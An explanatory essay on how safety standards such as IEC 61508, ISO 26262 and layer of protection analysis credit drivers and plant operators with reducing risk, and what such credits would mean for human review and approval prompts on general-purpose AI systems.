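# Crediting human controllability and oversight as risk reduction for general-purpose AI

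## What it means to credit a person with reducing risk

Safety engineers can require less of a machine when a person is ready to prevent the harm it might do, and they call this reduction in requirements a credit. A car maker may build a function to a less strict safety grade if ordinary drivers can cope with its failure. A chemical company may install a simpler automatic shut-off if an operator will hear an alarm and close a valve. Makers of AI chatbots similarly rely on people when they tell users to check the answers. Older industries already have tools for deciding whether such checking justifies a credit and how large it should be.

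### Risk, and how much of it to remove

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, a general standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting a valve before a tank overflows. Industry-specific versions include IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as petrol vapour or a moving car. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of the harm and its severity, so a hazard that often causes bruises and one that very rarely kills can carry comparable risks. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society".

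*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes three regions of risk. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. A risk in between is tolerable only if the company has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The scheme dates from 1992. HSE was still updating its web pages on the subject in 2025 but does not intend to change the principles.

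Suppose, for example, that the level control on a fuel tank fails once in five years, and that each failure causes an overflow, a fire and a death unless a safeguard prevents it. Each failure is a demand, meaning an occasion on which a safeguard has to act. If the company and its regulator will tolerate at most one such fire in 10,000 years, the safeguards can fail on no more than one in 2,000 demands. A safeguard's miss rate is the share of demands on which it fails (process engineers call this the "probability of failure on demand"), and its catch rate is the share on which it works. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the miss rate. An automatic shut-off working alone on this tank would need a miss rate of at most 0.0005, or a risk reduction factor of at least 2,000.

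An integrity level is a grade stating how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508 has four of them, the safety integrity levels or SILs. For safeguards that seldom have to act, they correspond to these bands:

| Level | Miss rate | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
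| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The lone shut-off falls in SIL 3. The level determines how much work the makers have to do. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that software needs more rigorous development and deeper evidence when the consequences of a malfunction are worse. A credit that moves a function down one level can therefore save a good deal of money.

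The bands in the table apply where demands come no more than once a year. For busier safeguards, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour, because the number of failures also depends on how often demands come. An operator who misses one demand in ten will miss one every fifty years if demands come five years apart, but about five a year if they come weekly.

### Two places for a person in the calculation

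Car makers account for human control at the start, when they rate a hazard. Under ISO 26262, engineers judge how severe the injuries could be, how much of ordinary driving exposes people to the situation, and how controllable it is. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the persons involved, possibly with support from external measures. Those persons can be the driver, the passengers or people near the vehicle. Together, the three ratings give either an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A up to D, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. Loss of braking on all wheels is rated D. A failure with the same severity and exposure would get a lower rating if most drivers could avoid the harm by braking or steering.

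Analysts assign that credit before anyone has designed a safeguard, by choosing one of a few controllability classes. They don't have to state a miss rate for the driver. An engineer who later receives a requirement rated ASIL B may never learn how much of that rating depends on an assumption about drivers.

In process plants, engineers usually credit the person later, as a protection layer, which is a safeguard they count separately because it works independently of the others. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* lists "alarms with defined operator response" among these layers, along with pressure relief devices and fire walls. Rausand requires every layer to address one particular hazardous event, dependably do what it was designed to do, share no cause of failure with any other layer the company claims, and allow regular checks that it still works.

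An operator who meets these conditions is assigned a probability of failure, which is multiplied by that of the other safeguards. Suppose the fuel tank also has an operator with a separate alarm, who closes the valve on nine demands out of ten. This miss rate of 0.1 is a common figure for operators, whether or not it is justified. The automatic shut-off is now needed on only one demand in ten, so its allowed failure probability rises tenfold, from 0.0005 to 0.005, and its requirement drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

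Part 5 of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), describes both the risk graph, a chart on which the chance of escaping the danger is one of the branches, and layer of protection analysis, the multiplication just described. An engineer who mixes the two methods can easily credit the same person twice, first by rating the hazard as avoidable because an operator will respond, and then by counting that response as a layer of protection.

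A third possibility is that the starting figure already includes the person's contribution. Fowler treats the driver of an ordinary car as part of its control system, so the accident rate on today's roads already reflects drivers' skill. This makes the person's contribution hard to see. In 2021 Grant Shapps, then British transport secretary, said that 85% of road accidents involve some human error, and Fowler calculates that this would cover roughly 1,450 of the 1,752 road deaths reported in the year to June 2019. Removing the driver would not necessarily prevent those deaths, because the statistics omit the countless occasions on which a driver prevented a crash, and an automated system would have to do as well on all of them. In the terms used above, accident records include the misses but not the demands, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from them.

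### What a false credit costs

Rausand represents the necessary risk reduction as a single length divided among the safeguards, so the part assigned to one is not required of the others. If a person is credited with more risk reduction than they provide, no other safeguard is required to make up the difference.

In the fuel tank example, the company bought a SIL 2 shut-off on the assumption that the operator would miss only one demand in ten, which would mean one fire in 10,000 years. If the operator actually misses half of the demands, the expected frequency is one fire in 2,000 years. If the operator always fails when the shut-off fails, perhaps because both depend on one level gauge, it is one in 1,000 years, and the operator doesn't reduce the risk. In either case, the shut-off would still meet its specification and the alarm would still sound when tested, so nothing at the site would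 look wrong.

British inspectors had reason to look into such credits after 2005, when a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot north of London overflowed and the vapour cloud exploded. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined 15 studies of overfilling that fuel storage sites had submitted to HSE. In 11 of them, both protection layers were alarms that relied on an operator's response. The studies usually put the chance that the operator would miss an alarm at 0.1, a figure from IEC 61511, without evidence that it held at the site. Many did not show that their layers were independent, and often the same level device seemed to serve more than one.

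One company in the sample went further, multiplying its estimated risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, which together cut the estimate by a factor of ten. The reviewers advised removing both figures, but they also thought some of the company's other figures were too cautious and judged its proposed SIL 2 shut-off reasonable overall. Chambers and colleagues reviewed only the paperwork, so their finding is that companies had not justified their credits. Nobody had measured how well the operators would actually have performed.

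In a later presentation on human reliability, HSE (2016) said it would not credit an operator as an independent layer if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's own sensor and display, acts through equipment that belongs to a different layer, or has other demands on their time.

Even a well-measured miss rate can flatter a safeguard if it covers only failures to act. Fowler writes the risk reduction that a safety function actually achieves as

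δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(l) − δR(c)

Here δR(max) is the risk reduction the function would achieve if it never failed. It is usually less than the whole risk, because the function cannot prevent harm in some situations. The term δR(l) is the reduction lost when the function does not operate, and δR(c) is the new risk created when it operates wrongly. The same terms apply to people. A driver can react at once and still hit a child, or can swerve into oncoming traffic to avoid a shadow. An operator can close the wrong valve. Fowler uses one failure figure to cover every cause, and a credit for a person needs the same treatment, so a demand that the person noticed too late to act on counts as a miss.

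### General-purpose AI and the person behind it

General-purpose AI is a model, such as a large language model, that people can use for many tasks its maker did not specify, from drafting a contract to summarising a patient's notes. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, for instance by running commands or sending messages. Forms of human oversight include review, where a person checks an output or a proposed action before it takes effect, and supervision, where a person watches the system run and can interrupt it. Agents that write software often have a small, frequent form of review called an approval prompt, which is a request for the user to allow or refuse one action.

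One test suggests that approval prompts reduce risk only slightly. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reported the test, which was run by Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code. Each of 1,053 paid testers worked through a session in which Anthropic had replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. If the other 86.4% count as misses, the risk reduction factor is about 1.2, compared with the ten that companies routinely claim for a plant operator. The figure is rough because paid testers may take less care than people protecting their own files.

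The greater autonomy of AI agents also makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a government-backed expert assessment.

The older methods also depend on somebody knowing the setting. McDermid and colleagues stress that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use. The same humanoid robot needs limits on its force in a care home, where it touches frail people, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to disable it before maintenance staff come near. Developers of the most capable AI models, by contrast, have written safety frameworks that focus mainly on what the model can do and less on where people will use it. A developer often cannot know whether the reader of an answer will be a specialist with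 an hour to spare or a student with no spare time. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to a particular use, is better placed to find out.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 notes that a person can form part of a safety-related system, but it does not cover human factors in the design of such systems in detail. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026. The scope of IEC's 2026 edition of *Functional safety* now includes clarifications on human factors and on artificial intelligence, which it classes as a software technology, but the human-factors requirements apply only to the hazard and risk analysis.

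Both ways of crediting a person can be applied to general-purpose AI. A developer might rate the hazard of wrong medical answers lower because a doctor will read them. A deployer might leave the rating alone and count the doctor afterwards, as a layer of protection that misses one error in ten. In each case, the developer or deployer demands less of the model because a person reads its output or can stop it. The question is whether this is justified and, if so, how much less they can demand.

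## Controllability ratings in automotive safety

ISO 26262 uses four controllability classes, C0 to C3, to credit drivers with reducing risk. Each class reflects the share of drivers who could avoid the harm if the failure happened to them. Analysts mostly consider the person at the wheel, whom *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes as an average driver in suitable condition and with standard training.

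Class C0, "controllable in general", has no percentage. In C1, "simply controllable", 99% or more of drivers can avoid the harm. The range is 90% to 99% for C2, "normally controllable", and below 90% for C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable". These figures come from an annex that ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) labels informative, so companies may treat them as guidance. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, C2 applies when 90% or more of drivers or other road users are "usually able to avoid harm", which leaves analysts to decide what "usually" means.

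### From three ratings to one integrity level

Analysts rate severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries that kill or may kill), and exposure from E0 (situations too improbable to consider) to E4 (situations that drivers meet all the time). If severity, exposure or controllability is rated zero, the hazard needs no ASIL. Otherwise, the standard combines the three ratings in a lookup table, which gives the same results as adding their digits. A total of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. A lower total calls only for ordinary quality management.

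Suppose that a fault in a steering system pulls a car out of its lane at motorway speed. The crash could kill, so the severity is S3, and motorway driving is common, so the exposure is E4. Everything then depends on the driver:

| Controllability | Drivers able to avoid the crash | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | under 90% | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |
| C2 | 90% to 99% | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
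| C1 | 99% or more | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| C0 | controllable in general | no sum | no ASIL |

Moving from C3 to C2 can lower a hazard's rating from ASIL D to ASIL C, which allows the hardware to fail ten times as often. The standard's target is less than one dangerous hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation for ASIL D, and less than one in 10 million for ASIL C. The tenfold difference fits the definition of C2, because if at least 90% of drivers cope, at most 10% fail, which gives a risk reduction factor of at least ten.

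The step from C2 to C1 again means that drivers fail to control the hazard a tenth as often, but the hardware target is the same for ASIL B as for ASIL C, and for B it is only a recommendation. The company saves mainly on development and testing, where the standard recommends fewer demanding methods. The last step, from C1 to C0, is worth the most because it takes the hazard from ASIL B to no ASIL. It is also the only step for which the standard gives no percentage.

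Credit also changes abruptly at the class boundaries. If 89% of drivers can steer back into the lane, the company gets no credit for controllability. At 90%, the required safety level drops by one letter, and it doesn't drop again until the share reaches 99%.

Monkhouse (2022) points out in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, that the ASIL has two meanings. Early in a project it grades the risk of a hazardous event, and later it sets how rigorously engineers must work. An early judgement about drivers can therefore determine how much testing the software receives.

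The choice of driving situation also affects the rating, because the same fault is easier to handle at some speeds than at others. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes a guide called J2980 that helps analysts choose situations and rate collision hazards for systems that control a vehicle's motion, such as brakes and steering. No guide can entirely stop an analyst from describing situations so narrowly that each looks rare, which Ellims and Monkhouse call "salami slicing" in *Agonising over ASILs*. For example, an analyst could reasonably give a very low exposure rating to encountering a cyclist on a motorway, because cyclists are rare there, but it is unclear how far such reasoning may go.

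### How engineers justify a rating

Most ratings rest on expert judgement. Monkhouse traces the automotive idea of controllability to DRIVE, a set of European research projects in the early 1990s, which sorted hazards into five categories, from a mere nuisance to uncontrollable, and matched them with integrity levels. A later project, CAST, simulated vehicle faults and found that the results correlated with analysts' earlier desk-based ratings. Specialists still rate controllability by combining their knowledge of a feature with their experience of handling vehicles. Monkhouse concedes that this may seem unscientific but thinks it was workable in an industry that changed its products slowly and kept nearly the same controls for a century.

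Some companies make controllability ratings more systematic by having experts test real vehicles. In *ISO 26262 Controllability Evaluation Technique by Expert Riders*, Kawakoshi, Kobayashi and Hasegawa (2015) had expert motorcyclists experience unintended acceleration and deceleration and assign a class to each. The riders gave similar ratings, which rose from C0 to C3 as the unintended acceleration grew stronger. They rated unintended deceleration in a turn C0 at every level tested. Their agreement shows that experts can apply the scale consistently, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary riders, who may not do what an expert expects.

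Engineers can also consult the examples in the standard's annex. Ellims and Monkhouse counted the control actions listed there and found that 12 of the 14 were either keeping to the intended path or braking to slow down or stop. They found no explanation of how to build the evidence behind a rating. This mattered to their work at Protean Electric, which made electric motors that fit inside a car's wheels, because a failed motor can push or drag on one side of the car and make it turn.

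Ellims and Monkhouse argue that controllability tends to decide the outcome in cases like theirs. The speed and geometry of a collision largely determine its severity, and the way people drive determines the exposure, so controllability is the only factor an engineer can do much about, even though nobody can dictate how a driver will react. Evidence about drivers is thin, because accident records include only the failures, and much of it is discouraging. Studies of emergency braking report reaction times from 0.32 seconds to more than four seconds, and drivers often brake too little or too late. Ellims and Monkhouse also cite research on disasters in which only 10% to 20% of people stayed calm, while about 75% were stunned and bewildered. On such figures, they write, the prospects for any rating better than C3 look bleak.

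One way to judge controllability is to distinguish reflexes from decisions. A response that takes less than half a second is almost entirely automatic. Drivers correct their steering within about 0.2 seconds when a gust of wind or a steering fault turns the car, because they have made similar corrections many times. They therefore respond quickly and suitably to a failure that feels like a gust. A failure that calls for an unfamiliar action, such as putting a moving car into neutral, requires thought, and in many failures of the drive system a second or more of thought is too long.

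The company could use this to design the failure itself. Ellims and Monkhouse set the limit for an unintended turn at the point where the car reaches the edge of its lane, which agreed with an earlier study of how much unexpected turning drivers tolerate. In 89 trial runs with induced motor faults, drivers' reaction times were generally within the range for a reflex. A fault of 600 newton metres brought the test car to the limit.

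Monkhouse gives a similar example from engine control. Engineers can require that a car never exceed the acceleration the driver requested by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second, and then build a monitor that cuts the engine's power before a fault breaks that limit. Credit obtained this way is stronger than credit based on opinion, because the machine has to keep its failures within the range that people have been shown to handle.

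Ellims and Monkhouse also criticise ISO 26262 for having no concept of partial control, although drivers often brake hard enough to make a crash less severe but not hard enough to avoid it. They worry most that engineers spend too much effort on the ASIL letter. If a safety requirement assumes that drivers will react in a way they do not, a company can develop the system with all the rigour of ASIL D and still end up with an unsafe car.

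### What twenty clean passes prove

The most direct evidence comes from tests on drivers who do not know that a fault is coming. Engineers trigger the fault in a simulator or on a test track and record whether each driver avoids the harm. Drivers who have experienced the fault will expect it again, so each can be tested by surprise only once.

The European car industry described such tests in a Code of Practice for driver assistance systems, first published in 2006. *ADAS Code of Practice* (2018), a commentary on that code, calls its heavy emphasis on controllability sensible, because the safety argument for driver assistance usually ends with the driver being responsible. EUCAR's *CoP ADF* (2022), a later code for automated driving, has separate sections on controllability tests, driver monitoring and differences between users.

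The original code accepts 20 successes out of 20 as sufficient evidence for class C2. To see what such a result proves, let *p* be the share of all drivers who could control the failure, and let *n* be the number of drivers tested, chosen at random. The probability that every one of them succeeds is

*p*ⁿ

If only 85% of drivers could cope, 20 clean passes would occur with probability 0.85²⁰, or about 0.039. Such a good result would be a surprise if the true share were 85%, and still more of one if it were lower. By convention, a tester claims 95% confidence in a share when a share no higher than that would produce the result at most 5% of the time. The smallest share that 20 clean passes can support is the twentieth root of 0.05, which is 0.861. For a required share *p*, the number of clean passes needed is

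*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*

This gives:

| Share of drivers to be demonstrated | Clean passes needed |
|---|---|
| 85% | 19 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

*How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), a paper from BMW, uses the same reasoning to confirm that 19 drivers would be enough to show 85% controllability. The paper suggests that the rule sets the number at 20 because whoever wrote it used a two-sided statistical test.

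The rule therefore requires less evidence than C2 calls for, because C2 begins at 90% and showing that would take 29 clean passes. At 85%, drivers provide a risk reduction factor of only 6.7, but they are rated as if they provided ten. The same arithmetic would apply to people who check AI output. If 20 reviewers each caught an error that a company had planted, the company would have shown a catch rate of at least about 86%, or a risk reduction factor of about seven.

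A test needs many more drivers if some of them fail. According to the BMW paper, showing 85% controllability takes 30 drivers if one fails and 40 if two fail. At the 99% level, each failure adds roughly 150 drivers. The paper also examines a rule in American guidelines on driver distraction under which a design passes if 21 of 24 participants meet the criteria. That is 87.5% of the sample, but it supports a claim of only around 70% for the population.

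Good designs can also fail a small test that requires every participant to succeed. If exactly 90% of drivers could handle a fault, all 20 participants would succeed only about 12% of the time. Even if 99% could handle it, at least one participant would fail in one test out of five or six. A company might then be tempted to try again. If the true share is 85% and the company repeats the test with new drivers until everyone succeeds, up to a maximum of five tests, it would get a passing result about 18% of the time instead of 4%. The BMW paper advises against adding participants after disappointing interim results, and recommends choosing the sample size and the acceptable number of failures beforehand. It suggests 59 participants as a reasonable size, since up to four could fail and the result would still support 85%.

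All these numbers also rest on the assumption that the participants resemble the drivers who will buy the car and behave in the test as they would on the road. People who know they are in a study may pay more attention than they would on a dull drive home.

Demonstrating class C1 in a test would require 299 drivers without a single failure. The BMW paper considers even a hundred or so participants impractical and recommends expert assessment instead. The largest percentage-based credit is therefore also the one that companies are least likely to test. The steering fault in the earlier example could move from ASIL C to ASIL B because specialists believe that 99% of drivers would cope, although a feasible experiment could have shown only that 85% or 90% would.

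### The driver that ratings take for granted

A controllability rating is valid only while somebody is driving in the way the analysts assumed. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes how this assumption can fail when engineers add self-driving equipment to an ordinary vehicle. The vehicle's makers may have accepted lower integrity levels for some components because a competent driver could handle their failures. Without a driver, the self-driving system has to handle those failures, and its makers may not know what they are.

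The paper's examples show how much drivers do that nobody has written down. Drivers press harder on the pedal if the brakes lose power assistance, keep the car under control after a tyre bursts, and get to the side of the road if debris shatters the windscreen. One driver whose headlights failed at speed had to steer by starlight while stopping the car. If a self-driving system cannot do these things, the safety argument is incomplete, even if every component still meets its original specification.

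Koopman and colleagues would like the makers of self-driving equipment to obtain the original controllability assumptions or reconstruct them. If that is impossible, they recommend that engineers analyse how the vehicle's components can fail and check that the self-driving system reacts safely. Engineers should also treat every defect reported in comparable production cars as possible, including a drivetrain that reports the opposite of the car's true direction of travel.

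The same problem can arise when an AI agent takes over office work. A company may have accepted a payment program with a weak check for duplicate invoices because a clerk would notice them. If an agent then replaces the clerk, the program works as well as before, but the company has lost a safeguard that may be undocumented.

Partly automated cars raise a subtler difficulty, because the driver is still there but has a different job. Monkhouse identifies three assumptions behind the traditional ratings. The first is that the driver always controls the vehicle and is responsible for it, an idea that goes back to the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. The second is that the driver is always part of the control loop, and so always knows what the car and the traffic are doing. The third is that when an electronic system fails, it can usually switch off and leave the driver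 to carry on.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, already strains these assumptions. The driver no longer works the pedals but must watch the system and brake if the car ahead stops sharply. Monkhouse notes, citing older research on industrial automation, that people are worse at monitoring an automated task than at doing it themselves. Lane-keeping assistance is more awkward, because adding it can undermine a rating that engineers made for a different system. Analysts may have rated a loss of power steering as controllable on the assumption of an attentive driver, but the driver who most needs help staying in lane is probably an inattentive one.

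The driver and the car may also perceive the road differently. Monkhouse's earlier University of York blog post, *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020), gives the example of graffiti on a road sign that misleads a camera controlling the car's speed. The driver can still read the sign, so has no reason to expect what the car does next. Monkhouse proposes a hazard analysis method that first lists which tasks belong to the driver and which to the automation, then looks for hazards caused by that division. Monkhouse tried it on several driving features but describes the result as a proof of concept.

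### Rating a vehicle without a driver

Engineers usually withdraw the credit for highly automated vehicles. They number driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, at level 3 the driver must take over when prompted, and at levels 4 and 5 the car does not rely on a driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* expects the rating generally to rise to C3 from level 3 upwards, because the person inside may be unable to control the car if they are blind, disabled or untrained. Even a capable person may need time to take over after doing something else. A steering fault rated ASIL B in an ordinary car, because 99% of drivers could handle it, becomes ASIL D at C3.

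C3 is a cautious default, but it gives a driverless car that can pull over safely after a fault the same rating as one that stops in a fast lane. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls it "potentially problematic" to address controllability for uncrewed vehicles. *Safety Verification for Evasive Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Vehicles with Enhanced Resolutions* (2024) instead redefines controllability as the ability of the vehicle's own emergency manoeuvre to avoid a hazardous event or lessen its consequences. This definition allows for partial success but no longer involves a person.

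*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary et al., June 2026) makes a more detailed proposal, dividing controllability into transferability and predictability. Several of the researchers work at Torc Robotics, a self-driving subsidiary of Daimler Truck.

Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand control from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. The classes run from T0, a seamless switch to a fully redundant system, to T3, no workable fallback. T1 might mean that the vehicle reliably reaches the hard shoulder, and T2 that it can only stop in its lane. Engineers would deliberately cause faults, measure how often the fallback succeeds, and base the class on the lower end of the confidence interval for that rate. They would also compare the class the vehicle was designed for with the class that test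 results support in a particular place. A truck designed for T0 might manage only T2 on a road with a blocked shoulder, and a gap of two classes would make the T0 claim invalid there.

Predictability brings people back into the calculation, this time those outside the vehicle. It measures how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to a move of their own. The proposal uses four measurements: how normal the vehicle's movement is for the situation, how clearly that movement shows what the vehicle will do next, whether the vehicle's signals match its movement, and how often it brakes or swerves without a visible reason. The worst of the four results determines the class, from P0 for the most predictable vehicles to P3 for the least.

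Shinde and colleagues combine the two as

C = min(3, T + Δ)

where Δ is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A vehicle with a reliable fallback (T1) and somewhat confusing behaviour (P2) would come out at 1 + 1 = 2, or C2. One that nobody can predict (P3) gets no better than C2, however good its fallback. The authors present the formula as an illustration and say that a standards body would have to calibrate it against data on real hazardous events.

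They also forbid double counting, so a company that uses a fallback to improve the controllability rating generally may not claim it again as a safety measure. The exception is a fallback that the company includes in the definition of the system under analysis and can justify relying on in the hazardous event.

The proposal is less clear about what the new score is for. Shinde and colleagues insist that it is supplementary evidence and does not relax the ASIL. Yet they also want analysts to use it when choosing the controllability class, and they note that a low score goes with a lower ASIL. For the steering fault, a score of C2 instead of the default C3 would mean ASIL C instead of ASIL D. If analysts followed the score, the company would receive credit for control exercised by the vehicle and the people around it, without a driver.

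ISO has not settled the matter. The vocabulary part of a new edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, was still a working draft in March 2026. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the edition would not appear until 2027.

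## Credit for operators in other industries

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), process engineers assign operators a miss rate instead of a class and multiply the estimated accident frequency by it. Makers of machines, weapons and medical devices credit people more roughly. In two fatal plane crashes, the pilots did not provide the risk reduction credited to them.

### Multiplying the layers

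A LOPA team starts with one harmful event and lists each failure that could set it off. British industry and regulators described the calculation after the Buncefield explosion, in the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). In simplified notation it is

*F* = Σ (*f* × *e* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *c*)

For each starting failure, *f* is its yearly frequency and *e* is the probability that the plant is in a state where it matters. The miss rates of the protection layers are *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, and *c* is the probability that harm follows once every layer has failed, for instance because someone is standing nearby. The team multiplies these factors for each starting failure and adds up the products to get *F*. If *F* is higher than the frequency the company accepts, dividing the accepted frequency by *F* gives the miss rate that an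 additional automatic shut-off must achieve.

*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces an example from a draft of IEC 61511. Rising pressure in a chemical reactor could burst a connected column and release flammable vapour. The pressure could rise if the cooling water stopped or the steam supply control failed. The plant had lost its cooling water once in 15 years, which the team rounded up to once in ten years.

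| Factor | Cooling water lost | Steam control fails |
|---|---|---|
| Starting failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Something ignites the vapour | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Temperature control fails to cut the steam | 0.1 | no credit |
| Operator fails to respond to the alarm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Somebody is in the area | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Result per year | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 |

The two results add up to 0.0000011 a year, or about one fire with somebody nearby every 900,000 years. If the company will accept only one such fire every ten million years, it would need a further shut-off with a miss rate of about 0.09, which is just inside the SIL 1 range.

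The team gave the operator a miss rate of 0.1 because somebody is always in the control room and the alarm uses a different controller from the temperature control. That reasoning fits the first column, but the figure looks doubtful in the second. The alarm measures the flow of cooling water, which a steam fault would not change, so it would not sound. A pressure alarm on the reactor might alert the operator instead, but it runs through the ordinary control system, which includes the failed steam control. The operator would also need a way to shut off the steam without the faulty valve.

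If the team removed the operator's credit from that column, the total fire frequency would rise about ninefold, to one fire in 100,000 years, and the additional shut-off would have to meet SIL 2. Analysts therefore have to justify the operator's credit separately for each starting failure.

### Earning a factor of ten

Companies have a good reason to want a person in the sequence. As Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) point out in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. All three are consultants who favour crediting operators, but they attach many conditions to doing so.

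The Process Safety Leadership Group treats the alarm as only one part of the layer. The operator must also observe it, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out, and the company must show that all four steps fit in the time available. The alarm needs a high priority and a clear meaning so that the operator can pick it out when many others are sounding. The group advises caution in giving any credit if the operator may have to ask a supervisor what to do. It also tells analysts to consider new staff, and experienced staff who have never seen the alarm, before deciding that the right response is obvious.

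Time is the condition engineers can most easily build into the plant. Bridges and colleagues usually want the operator to finish within half the time the process takes to reach the point of no return. They also want this allowance to exceed five minutes for work entirely from the control room and ten minutes for work out in the plant.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* shows how to convert such times into distances below the top of a tank. In its example, the level in a 20-metre-high tank can rise 4 centimetres a minute at the maximum fill rate of 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The high-level alarm sounds when the fuel is 28 centimetres below the top, which gives the operator five minutes before an automatic shut-off acts and seven before the tank overflows.

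Bridges and colleagues use a screening test under which seven minutes would be too short to assume a miss rate of 0.1 without further work. The test accepts that rate on expert judgement alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit criteria and instructions, can respond without other people, and can see whether the action is working. If any of these conditions isn't met, the company has to calculate a miss rate or collect data at its own site. Allowing 15 minutes on the example tank would mean moving the alarm to 60 centimetres below the top and losing some storage space.

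The instructions are a troubleshooting guide for each alarm, covering what to do immediately, how to decide whether the alarm is real, how to find and fix the cause, and how to bypass the problem. Everyone who might be on duty needs training in the guide, including people who cover for holidays and illness. Operators often have no time to read it when the alarm sounds, so *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) recommends practising until the response is automatic. This may take one drill per operator per alarm per year.

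Companies can use the drills as evidence, but the results accumulate slowly. By the arithmetic used for driver tests, 29 drills without a miss would support a miss rate of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. A plant with ten operators would need almost three years to run that many. Bridges would let a company switch to expert judgement after the first year or two, so it might stop collecting evidence before it had enough.

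The operator must also be independent of whatever went wrong. Bridges and colleagues give no credit to operators for correcting their own mistakes, because the tiredness, distraction or bad instructions that caused the mistake are probably still there. The Process Safety Leadership Group is slightly less strict. If a tank's ordinary level gauge fails, the company may still be able to credit the operator who was filling the tank, provided that a separate alarm alerts them. If the operator simply forgot to stop filling, the company may have to give up the credit.

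Someone must also check that the conditions for crediting operators still hold. Bridges and colleagues suggest auditing the training, procedures and drill records after one year and then every five years. INERIS, the French institute for industrial risk, assesses safeguards that depend on people by their independence, effectiveness and response time.

### Why the credit stops at ten

IEC 61511 does not let companies claim a miss rate below 0.1 for an ordinary alarm and the operator who answers it. The limit applies to the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and valve, even if one part fails less often. A company that wants a larger credit has to treat the chain as a safety instrumented function, the same category as an automatic shut-off, and meet the standard's requirements for SIL 1. A specialist must then estimate how often people fail at each of the four steps.

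British inspectors apply the same boundary. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, updated in 2020, classes an alarm with a risk reduction factor of up to ten as a "low integrity" function. Above ten, inspectors expect the company to apply IEC 61511 in full. The guidance does not specify what reliability a company should assign to the operator, because the methods for estimating it require expertise and are prone to error.

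The Process Safety Leadership Group rules out SIL 2 or higher for any function that includes an operator's response. *Instrumented Systems Used in Safety Significant and Hazardous Processes Design Guidance* (2014), from the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos (LANL), explains that the miss rate of a whole function is roughly the sum of the miss rates of its parts. This makes SIL 2 hard to reach with an operator in the function. The typical figures that Frederickson reproduces give a trained person who is not under stress a miss rate of 0.01, which is the most SIL 2 allows for the whole function and leaves no allowance for failures of the sensor or the valve.

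The same list gives people under stress a miss rate between 0.5 and 1.0, so a trained person could provide a risk reduction factor of 100 on a calm day but only one to two in an emergency. The usual miss rate for answering an alarm, 0.1, corresponds to a factor of 10, which lies between the two. Its accuracy at a particular plant depends on how closely the event resembles the calm case.

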